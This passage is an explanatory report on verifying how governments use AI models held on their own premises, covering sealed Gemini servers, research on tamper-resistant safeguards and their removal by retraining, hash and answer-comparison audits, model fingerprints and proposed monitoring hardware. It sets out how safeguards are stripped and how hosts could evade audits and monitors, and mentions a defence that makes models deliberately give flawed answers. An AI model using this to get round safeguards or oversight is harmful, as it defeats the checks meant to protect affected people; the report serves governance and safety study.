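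The logs might not identify the person responsible either. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025), customers using the first preview had to connect through a service account, which identifies a program. Unless the ministry kept its own records, an investigator might learn which program sent a request but not which official was using it.

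Attestation can make logs more trustworthy by showing that the genuine logging software was running when the server started, but someone outside the ministry still has to read the logs. Researchers have proposed hardware that would record or restrict use, but Google describes no such hardware in its guides to these products.

### What reaches Google

| | Connected version | Air-gapped version | Cirrascale's disconnected server |
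|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Customer buys a server that Google has certified | Google supplies it | Cirrascale or the customer owns it |
| Connection to Google | Constant | None | None, except perhaps for updates |
| Updates | Google manages the software | Site operator brings them in on a portable device | Brief private connection, or a replacement server |
| What leaves the building | Attestation reports, management data and some performance figures | Whatever the operator or customer chooses to send | Whatever the customer chooses to send, plus any figures needed for billing |

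Even with a connected server, Google should learn little about what officials ask. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises customers that all their data can stay on their premises. The server contacts Google for management, attestation and model downloads, and sends some performance figures to Google's monitoring service. It also contacts a "recitation check service". Google generally uses "recitation" to mean answers that repeat existing text too closely, so this check presumably concerns what the model writes. Google does not explain in the installation guide what information the server sends for this check.

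An air-gapped site doesn't have to send anything out over a network. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*, the system is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google tests and certifies each security patch, somebody carries it into the site on a secure device, and the system installs it automatically.

How much Google learns about such a site therefore depends mostly on who operates it. According to Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the operator maintains the machines, installs upgrades and monitors security alerts and logs. The operator can be Google, a company the customer trusts, or the customer itself. If Google operates the site, its staff can check directly whether the system is intact, even though no data crosses the air gap. Google may hear nothing from a site the customer operates until the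 customer asks for help or a new version. In its launch announcement, Google did not say who would operate the Singapore sites.

Even with staff on site, Google wouldn't necessarily learn how officials use the model. The operator is the system's highest-level administrator, but only an administrator on the customer's side can grant access to the customer's data. The built-in monitoring looks for signs of intrusion, such as an account that requests unusual privileges. An analyst who searches journalists' emails with an approved account and a manager's permission would probably not trigger it. Google describes the audit trails as "immutable", but the system's log retention period is adjustable.

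Billing could give the supplier a little more information. Cirrascale offers a flat price per server, a price per user, or a price based on how much text the model processes. The last option requires someone to report the total amount of text, which, like Microsoft's storage records, could reveal a sudden jump in activity but not its purpose. A customer who wanted to share less could choose the flat price.

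Driggers said that to update Gemini for customers who can never connect their machine to an outside network, Cirrascale would unplug the server, erase it and bring a new one with the latest version. The supplier could then check whether the old machine was still there and whether it had a tamper marker. But because the server's data would be erased, the swap would leave no record of what the ministry had asked.

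### What the published terms cover

Google and its partners sell this technology as protection for the supplier's model and the customer's data. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the aim is to protect "model weights and prompt data in use". The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* likewise says that nobody else can view or change the customer's prompts and that nobody can tamper with the owner's model. Hiding prompts from outsiders makes it harder to verify use, because the prompts are also hidden from a verifier.

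Google allows customers to use the connected preview only for evaluation and testing, not for commercial or production work, and they may not disclose its answers to third parties. In the ordering and installation guides, Google describes no way of checking whether customers comply. It mentions a technician's visit to install the software, but no later inspection, audit of prompts or duty to hand over logs. Google's general service terms, which also apply to the preview, or a government's own contract could give Google the right to make such checks.

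On Google's own cloud, automated classifiers look for signs that a customer is breaking the rules, and Google may log suspicious prompts to investigate them, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. The product guides describe no equivalent for Gemini on a customer's premises. Adding one would be technically possible on a connected server, but many governments want a sealed server so that no foreign company can read their prompts.

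## Experiments on keeping safeguards in a model and detecting changes to it

A sealed server protects a model only while its hardware resists tampering by the host government. A government that gets past the seal, or receives the weights outright, can retrain the model as it likes. The supplier could build in safeguards that survive further training, or check afterwards whether anyone has changed the model. Researchers have tried both, mostly on open-weight models. Their results are relevant to a full hand-over because a government with its own copy can do anything to it that someone who downloads an open model can.

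People already remove the safeguards from open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a training method they presented as the first to withstand a wide variety of attacks that retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining it. After each simulated attack, the developer measures how much of the safeguard is left and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. Each adjustment must also preserve as much of the model's general ability as possible.

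The researchers applied TAR to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. They aimed to remove specialist knowledge that could help someone build weapons or break into computers, and measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 training steps, each of which makes a small change to the weights. The table shows the share of questions the model got right. Guessing would score 25%, so a score near that means the safeguard held.

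| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Best of four other methods, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR clearly beat the other methods, but it lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A government paying for a frontier model would probably notice a loss that large.

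TAR did less to preserve refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version. Tamirisa and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had limited computing power and would not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost. That is reasonable for a lone hacker, but a state could pay for far more than 500 steps.

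### What happened when others attacked the defences

Later tests were much less encouraging. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

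*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works properly. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

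Five of the 21 models had published defences, including TAR. The TAR model's worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended version. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. One of these, Booster, cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might stop someone making a brief attempt, but a government could keep trying.

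Hossain and colleagues found that retraining a model could weaken its safeguards even when the training data was harmless. An interior ministry that retrained its model to work better in the national language might therefore accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They reviewed 15 defences and found that each assumes a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or a small change to the weights. They then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, continuing each attack for three passes through the same training data. In all 72 runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. In most of these runs, it rose during the first pass,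 much as it did in undefended models. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive attack, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one at the end.

A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout the attacks. But the defended model was less capable from the start, with a general ability score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that VAA would last, because an attack longer than any they tried might still defeat it. They ran each attack only once, with one dataset, so repeating the experiment could change the exact figures for any one defence.

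*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a newer kind of defence that leaves a model open to retraining but makes it respond to harmful requests after an attack with fatally flawed instructions that don't work. The study tested eight defended models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B, which are larger than most models in research of this kind. Seven met the study's standards for effectiveness and usefulness, and after attacks they gave fatally flawed answers between 51% and 90% of the time. The eighth did so only 20% of the time, half the required rate. On prompts held out from the rest of the study, the defence raised the rate of flawed answers by 76 percentage points for Google's gemma-4 but by only about 14 for gpt-oss-20b.

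Flawed answers would frustrate an attacker who couldn't tell good instructions from bad ones, but a state's own specialists might spot the mistakes. Governments could also be reluctant to accept a model with this defence. American judges accepted that Claude's trained refusals gave the Pentagon a reason to doubt whether the model would work when needed. A defence ministry would presumably worry even more about a model that can give wrong answers on purpose, and would want strong evidence that this never happened in permitted work.

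### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The defences above try to suppress what a model has already learned, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop a model from learning about biological threats. They searched the training data for related terms, such as names of pathogens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which decided what to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

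The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models knew much less about the biological topics but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attacks of up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, lasting more than ten times as long as the earlier defences the team compared them with. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the team had added to another model after training.

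This is the strongest published result on making a safeguard last, but it covers a narrow kind of safeguard. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a document, which a state laboratory could easily provide. Adding one of the older defences reduced this problem, but no model withstood the team's strongest combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get similarly durable results.

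Filtering training data would also be hard to fit to a government contract, because the supplier would have to plan the restriction before training the model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. A ministry that bought a model to defend its networks would need one with knowledge of attacks. Filtering would do even less to prevent the use of a model for surveillance, because surveillance doesn't require dangerous knowledge that a supplier could filter out.

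### From small models to a government vault

The researchers are cautious about how much these methods would slow down a capable attacker. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make the work burdensome. They point out that an attack lasting thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the burden may be small.

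O'Brien and colleagues likewise describe 10,000 steps as "not a very large amount". They argue that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more. They think good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset and tests for their experiments cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. That cost could deter a small group, but it is modest for a government, which may already employ the necessary experts.

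Most of the models in these studies are also far smaller than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. The limited evidence on larger models offers little reason to think size protects against tampering. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 after tampering, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Both scores were higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same attack.

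Companies have not reported much practical experience either. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. None of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI had published tests of what tampering could do to its model, gpt-oss. No public test of these defences on a closed frontier model was known as of early December 2026.

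### Checking the weights file with a hash

A supplier that can't rely on the safeguards to survive can still try to detect whether someone has altered the model. The simplest check is to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with that of the original. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, the chance that two different files match by accident is negligible.

The supplier computes a hash of the weights before delivery. A third-party verifier needs only this hash for comparison, not a copy of the weights. But someone has to hash the file in the vault. If the ministry does this and reports the result, the verifier has to trust the ministry. An inspector who hashes the file in person would still need remote attestation, or other evidence, to confirm that the ministry's system loads that file.

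A mismatch can also be hard to interpret. The hash changes both when the ministry removes the refusals and when it merely compresses the weights to run on fewer chips, and the hash doesn't show how much of the model is different.

A matching hash is not evidence that the filters are running, because they are not part of the weights file. Casper and colleagues call it "trivial" for someone who has the model to disable them. A match also does not rule out other copies, because the file in the vault would produce the same hash even if the ministry had copied it and retrained the copies.

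### Comparing a running model's answers with a reference copy

A verifier can also test the system that officials use by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the original model's. Research on such tests began as a way to protect consumers, because many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a dishonest one could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

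*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks for changes to a model by statistically comparing two sets of answers, one from the company's service and one from a trusted copy. A single answer proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random, but a large enough difference between the two sets suggests that they came from different models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a test based on one-token answers, reports that the 2024 study found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the Llama services it audited. Some of those companies may only have compressed the model.

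A subtle change can escape such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their compressed versions. Software trained to recognise a model by its writing style did no better than guessing, at around 50% accuracy, although earlier researchers had reached about 98% when telling different models apart. The two-sample test also did poorly, detecting the change in smaller models less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. Asking a model to identify itself did not help, because models rarely gave accurate details such as their size.

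The best recent results come from *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies. The verifier needs the text of the answers and a copy of the original weights, which a supplier has. The verifier uses the original model to score how unlikely each answer's wording is, compared with what would be expected if that model had written it. An honest company's settings, such as how much randomness it allows, tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected value. If there are more of these than the genuine model produces under a range of ordinary settings, the service fails the test.

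The researchers tried this on 26 services they had classed as honest, which ran Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. To measure detection, they replaced a tenth of the genuine answers with answers from another model and tested 200 answers at a time. The table shows how often the method detected the substitution when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

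| Model that wrote a tenth of the answers | Short answers with fixed settings | Longer answers with the provider's usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same release | 83% | 99% |
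| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

The method easily recognised a model from another company but had more trouble with the previous version of the same model. In one case it missed the substitution completely, and it caught only 7% of cases when the older version wrote a quarter of the answers. A ministry that had altered its model would probably use the altered version for everything, which should make detection easier. But a retrained copy could resemble the original more closely than any of the substitutes in these tests, and the reported results don't cover that case.

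In some ways, *API-TAIL* would suit a closed vault. An inspector could put 200 questions to the system in one visit and take away only the answers for analysis, which costs very little, without having to read any of the ministry's own prompts. But the 26 services did not include ten others, which the researchers analysed separately because the companies running them had compressed the weights heavily, added their own standing instructions or ignored a requested setting. A ministry might well do some of these things for good reasons, so the false alarm rate could be higher in a vault.

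Detecting changes is harder when the host is uncooperative. The *API-TAIL* tests simulated dishonest companies by mixing answers from two models, so nobody was trying to outwit the verifier. Cai and colleagues considered a host that recognises test questions and treats them differently, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this by using questions that look like ordinary traffic. That may work for a commercial service with thousands of anonymous customers, but in a government vault the ministry would know when the inspector was visiting and could see every question. Cai and colleagues concluded that tests based only on text have serious limits, and they suggested hardware that can prove which model is running. A verifier could also recompute a sample of the ministry's recorded answers, but only if it could trust the records.

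Even a perfect result would identify only the model that the inspector questioned on that day, not what officials use it for.

### Fingerprints that survive changes

In this research, "fingerprint" can mean either a hash, which changes whenever the file does, or a mark meant to stay recognisable after someone modifies the model. The second kind could help a supplier tell whether a suspicious copy found outside the vault came from its own weights.

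Casper and colleagues describe two main approaches. The first is watermarking, in which the developer adds a recognisable feature to the model before delivery. The feature can be an unusual response to particular inputs, which a verifier can look for by querying the model, or a faint pattern in the weights, which a verifier can find only with access to the file. If a supplier gave each government a differently marked copy, the mark on a leaked copy could show which government had received it. In the second approach, which needs no preparation, researchers compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other or they were trained independently. A newer method can do this from the models' behaviour alone.

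Neither watermarks nor tests of whether one model descends from another are yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between a supplier and a state. Casper and colleagues report that common changes, including compression and further training, can make watermarks in a model's output undetectable. Watermarks in the weights can be more durable, but sophisticated tampering can defeat them too. There is no standard test of how long watermarks last, so error rates are hard to compare between studies. Tests of descent struggle with models that combine several parents, and Casper and colleagues say more robust methods would be needed against people who actively hide a model's origin. A government that had secretly copied its supplier's weights would have a strong reason to hide where they came from.

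A durable fingerprint is also better evidence of where a model came from than of whether it has been modified. A supplier that finds its mark in a model on a criminal group's server has good reason to think that its weights have leaked. Finding the same mark in the ministry's copy confirms that copy's origin, but the ministry could have removed the safeguards without disturbing the mark.

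## Proposals for hardware that records or limits how a model is used

To find out what officials do with a model between inspections, a verifier needs a continuous record that the host state can't edit undetected. Researchers have proposed several kinds of hardware that could produce such a record, some of which could also stop a model from running outside agreed limits.

Researchers designed most of these systems for treaties between rival powers, such as an agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of very large models. They therefore planned for an opponent with a state's resources, which a supplier checking on a national vault would also face. But they concentrated on detecting secret training, while a supplier would mostly want to know about inference.

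### A second processor beside the AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is one of the most ambitious designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a technical substitute for a neutral inspector, because rival states would struggle to find an institution they all trusted with their secrets. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

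The design seals each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second device, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate detection system wipes the guarantee processor's secret keys, including its signing key. An optional setting would also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

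The signed statements, called receipts, record what data a chip processed and how. For inference, a receipt could show that a particular model produced an answer while particular safeguards were running. The processors can also combine receipts from many chips and leave out the details. For example, if three chips each did part of a job, the combined receipt could show only that the total number of operations was below an agreed limit.

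Petrie and colleagues describe one application, "controlled deployment", that closely resembles a national vault. A leading developer's model would run on flexHEG devices held by another state. That state would have private access that nobody could revoke, and the developer could be confident that the state could not modify the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards. If the hardware worked as planned, this would settle most questions about custody and integrity, but it would restrict how the state used the model only as far as the safeguards did.

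Both sides would have to trust the device. The host state would need to know that the device contained no back door for spying, and the supplier would need to know that the host state could not break into it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design, monitoring the factories and taking apart a sample of the finished devices. They still think early versions would need occasional physical inspections, since nobody could justify complete trust in hardware with no record of real-world use.

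In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare ways to build this hardware. The most secure is to make the guarantee processor part of the AI chip or its circuit board, which requires the chip maker's help. They estimate that this might take one to four years, and that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. A supplier equipping one vault would not have to wait for that displacement, because it would need only enough new chips for that site.

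Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might be able to detach it more easily. Changes to software or firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, would be quickest and would depend on whatever security the chips already have.

Both reports describe designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use but no complete flexHEG device. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Two years later, no complete device was publicly known to be in use.

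### Accounting for all the computing

Receipts show what work chips did, but they do not rule out other work. Researchers propose compute accounting to rule out large undeclared jobs. The operator of a data centre declares all of its work, and the verifier checks whether the declared jobs would have used all of the chips' capacity. If so, the chips could not also have run a large secret job.

Petrie and colleagues give the example of an organisation that uses AI chips only to run simulations unrelated to AI. At the end of the month, it combines the receipts for all its simulations into one signed statement that the chips did no AI work. The guarantee processors also confirm when chips were idle or switched off, so idle time doesn't look like missing work. The verifier learns nothing about the simulations.

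In a vault, the same method could show that the chips had spent many hours on something other than answering questions with the licensed model, such as retraining it. Like a cloud company's billing records, it would not show that the user had switched the model from processing server records to processing journalists' emails.

Small gaps in the method also matter less for a treaty on giant training runs than for a vault. The treaty can still work if a few per cent of the computing goes unexplained, because that is too little for a forbidden run. But a ministry could use a few per cent of a vault's capacity to search a great many emails.

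### Running a sample of the work again

An operator could submit false declarations that add up to the expected total, so the verifier also needs to test them. It could, for example, rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on trusted machines and compare the results. For these reruns, Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the material, which they describe as a tall order.

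*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a working system that lets customers check the work of a cloud company that retrains or runs a proprietary model for them. The company divides the model's calculations into blocks. As the model runs, the company saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer a hash of them, which commits the company to those numbers.

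Later, the customer chooses a block to check. A protected area of an ordinary processor confirms that the saved numbers match the hash, recalculates the block and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer receives only the verdict, not the weights. Because each check covers one block, the protected area doesn't need enough memory for the whole model.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on several open models and report that it added modest overhead. That makes it far more practical than purely mathematical proofs of correct computation, which they say can add up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. But AFTUNE relies on the protected area being secure, and their study did not cover attacks on that area. In a vault, it would therefore have the same weakness as the sealed server against an owner with physical access.

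Sampling works well against frequent cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the chance of finding at least one false record, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false and *k* is the number the verifier checks at random. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are.

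The chance of detection falls quickly when cheating is rare. If one record in 100,000 is false, the same 3,200 checks have only about a 3% chance of finding one. The checks also detect only false records. If the ministry truthfully records a forbidden search, rerunning the search will reproduce the answer and the record will pass.

### Recording all the traffic of an AI cluster

Sampling records is reliable only if the operator can't leave any out. To prevent omissions, Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would monitor the cables between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

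Later, the verifier could pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Staff or software there could confirm the match and rerun the computation without showing the text to the verifier. This suits a secretive host state better than a live feed of its prompts. However, the state would have to keep everything the device had hashed for as long as the agreement required, which for an intelligence agency would include all its secret prompts.

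Unusually, the design by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't require the two sides to share a processor that both trust. FlexHEG devices do, and that trust is hard to establish because either side might suspect the other of tampering with a chip during design or manufacture. The design instead uses passive optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre-optic cable. The operator can use its share of the light to see exactly what the verifier receives and confirm that it contains only the expected hashes. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can choose them.

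Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues published a specification and estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. They assume that someone is physically monitoring the building to make sure no other cable leaves it. They leave other researchers to work out the secure facility, the method of rerunning the work and which uses are allowed.

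The device would make it hard to get results out of the data centre without leaving a record, though it would not prevent secret work inside. That could still help against surveillance, because a list of a journalist's contacts is useful only when it reaches an official. But the verifier would have to pick the right hash from an enormous number, then need a rule for deciding whether the search behind it was forbidden.

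### KNOX: tying each answer to the model that produced it

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a working system, also called KNOX, that includes such a rule. The system monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools such as email. It was built for regulatory sandboxes, where European regulators let companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them.

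KNOX runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip, using the confidential computing features of both. Each time a model produces an output, KNOX signs a record that ties the output to the input and to a hash of the weights. A company therefore can't claim that one model produced an answer when another did. A verifier can check the record later without seeing the weights.

KNOX also restricts what an agent may do. Before a task begins, a planning model lists the steps the task should involve. A monitor blocks any step that isn't on the list. It records permitted and blocked steps in a chain of hashes, so deleting or reordering an entry leaves evidence.

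Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 simulated cases, using open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters as the agents. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, beyond the overhead of confidential computing itself, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks.

The legal checks were less reliable. KNOX uses another language model to assess whether each disclosure of personal data complies with European or American privacy law, based on the sender, the recipient, the person the data concerns, the type of data and the terms of sharing. For example, the result may differ depending on whether a hospital's agent sends a patient's test results to an insurer for payment or to a marketing company.

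The judge blocked all the forbidden disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, Google's Gemma-3-12B. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the permitted disclosures. A regulator testing a product can tolerate these errors because it is looking for a general pattern. A supplier would need to be much more certain before accusing a government of breaking its agreement based on one flagged prompt.

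Of the systems built so far in this research, KNOX comes closest to judging use automatically, but it protects against a different wrongdoer. Duddu and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest and that an attacker has planted malicious instructions in outside material, such as a web page the agent reads. In a vault, the user's own request might be dishonest. KNOX would draw up its plan from that request, and only the legal judge could object. Duddu and colleagues also trust the chip makers and exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

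### Six ways to check the same agreement

Since every method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how several could back one another up. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a weakness in one need not compromise the others.

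| Layer | What it does | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they run | Limited versions exist, but their security record is mixed |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Unbuilt in their strongest form, which needs redesigned networking hardware |
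| Analogue sensors | Power meters and other instruments test whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved and imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet verifiers regularly and can report violations in confidence | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff within agreed limits | Close to ready |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations, with or without cooperation | Already in use |

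Each layer is supposed to both test whether declared work is genuine and permitted and look for undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. The researchers expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until there is substantial progress.

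*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a somewhat more optimistic timeline. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Work on sensors has continued, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks at whether the electricity flowing into a chip can confirm the workload its operator has declared.

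Features built into chips can monitor a model's activity most closely, but flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. They suggest separate devices as a way to avoid this problem, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and attach them to chips already in use. These devices monitor the chips from outside, so they give less precise information about what a model is doing.

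The six layers are also better suited to verifying a treaty than to monitoring a single secure installation, because Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Google's partner Cirrascale offers Gemini on one server with eight chips, so a ministry could run a capable model at a scale these methods would largely not cover.

The human layers also work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation, but a small group of vetted analysts could run a secret surveillance programme. Small groups can leak too, as when Israeli intelligence officers spoke to reporters about Unit 8200's archive, but a supplier could hardly plan on that. Baker and colleagues add that automation may reduce the number of people who know what an AI project is doing.

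### Why every copy matters

Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring inference requires monitoring every copy of a model. They see promise in using very strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

A supplier has reason to prefer few sites, because each new vault needs its own guards, devices and inspectors, and a failure at any vault could release an unmonitored copy.

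Scher and Thiergart also stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For instance, they suggest inspectors could confirm that a group of 128 chips has only a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still send and receive text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run spread over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable today but notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring.

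### Licences that expire

Hardware could also give the supplier some control over a model after delivery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key, the licence, unlocks a chip for a fixed number of operations. After that, the chip shuts down or runs slowly until its operator obtains another licence. The paper suggests this for chips exported to countries with a high risk of theft or resale, since a stolen chip would soon stop being useful.

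An expiring licence is more reliable than a stop signal. As Petrie and colleagues explain, the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and could block the signal. A chip that needs a licence stops when no renewal arrives. Licences can also suit an air-gapped site. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions delivering them on a storage device if the normal connection fails.

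Petrie and Aarne describe how a chip's licence could be renewed only after auditors had seen evidence that the chip had been used within the rules. In a vault, this would give the supplier leverage similar to NSO's threat to suspend customers who refuse to cooperate. A ministry that turned auditors away would lose the use of its chips when the current licence ran out.

A licence scheme can fail in ways that harm an honest user. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that issue licences, the chips would stop working for good. It recommends backups in several places, licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't cause an immediate shutdown, and keys that work only when several independent parties agree. A defence ministry would probably want much longer licences, but those would also give it more time to misuse the model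 after an audit.

Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might be able to add licensing to existing chips, probably with substantial help from the chips' designers. Such firmware would offer less protection than a purpose-built enclosure against an owner who attacks the hardware.

### Would a host state accept this hardware?

A government that wants to keep its questions to the model secret may refuse any device that reads them. The usual proposal is for the device to analyse the data on the spot and send out only a verdict. That works for a precise rule, such as a limit on the number of operations. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that some claims are too vague to check automatically, so someone has to examine the detailed records. They suggest that the verifier's representative could do this in a supervised room and leave with only what they remember.

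An intelligence agency might object even to that, because a single remembered name could expose an operation. Both reports raise the possibility of using an AI auditor instead. Baker and colleagues note that the auditor's memory could be wiped afterwards, but in 2025 they thought it was unclear when AI agents would be reliable enough. The two sides would also have to agree on which model to trust.

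The off-switch is a harder problem politically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licences as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies, and treats this as an advantage. But after Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, many governments would see that power as a reason to refuse the hardware. Petrie and colleagues concede that states could regard even internationally agreed rules as a violation of sovereignty if they were built into their chips.

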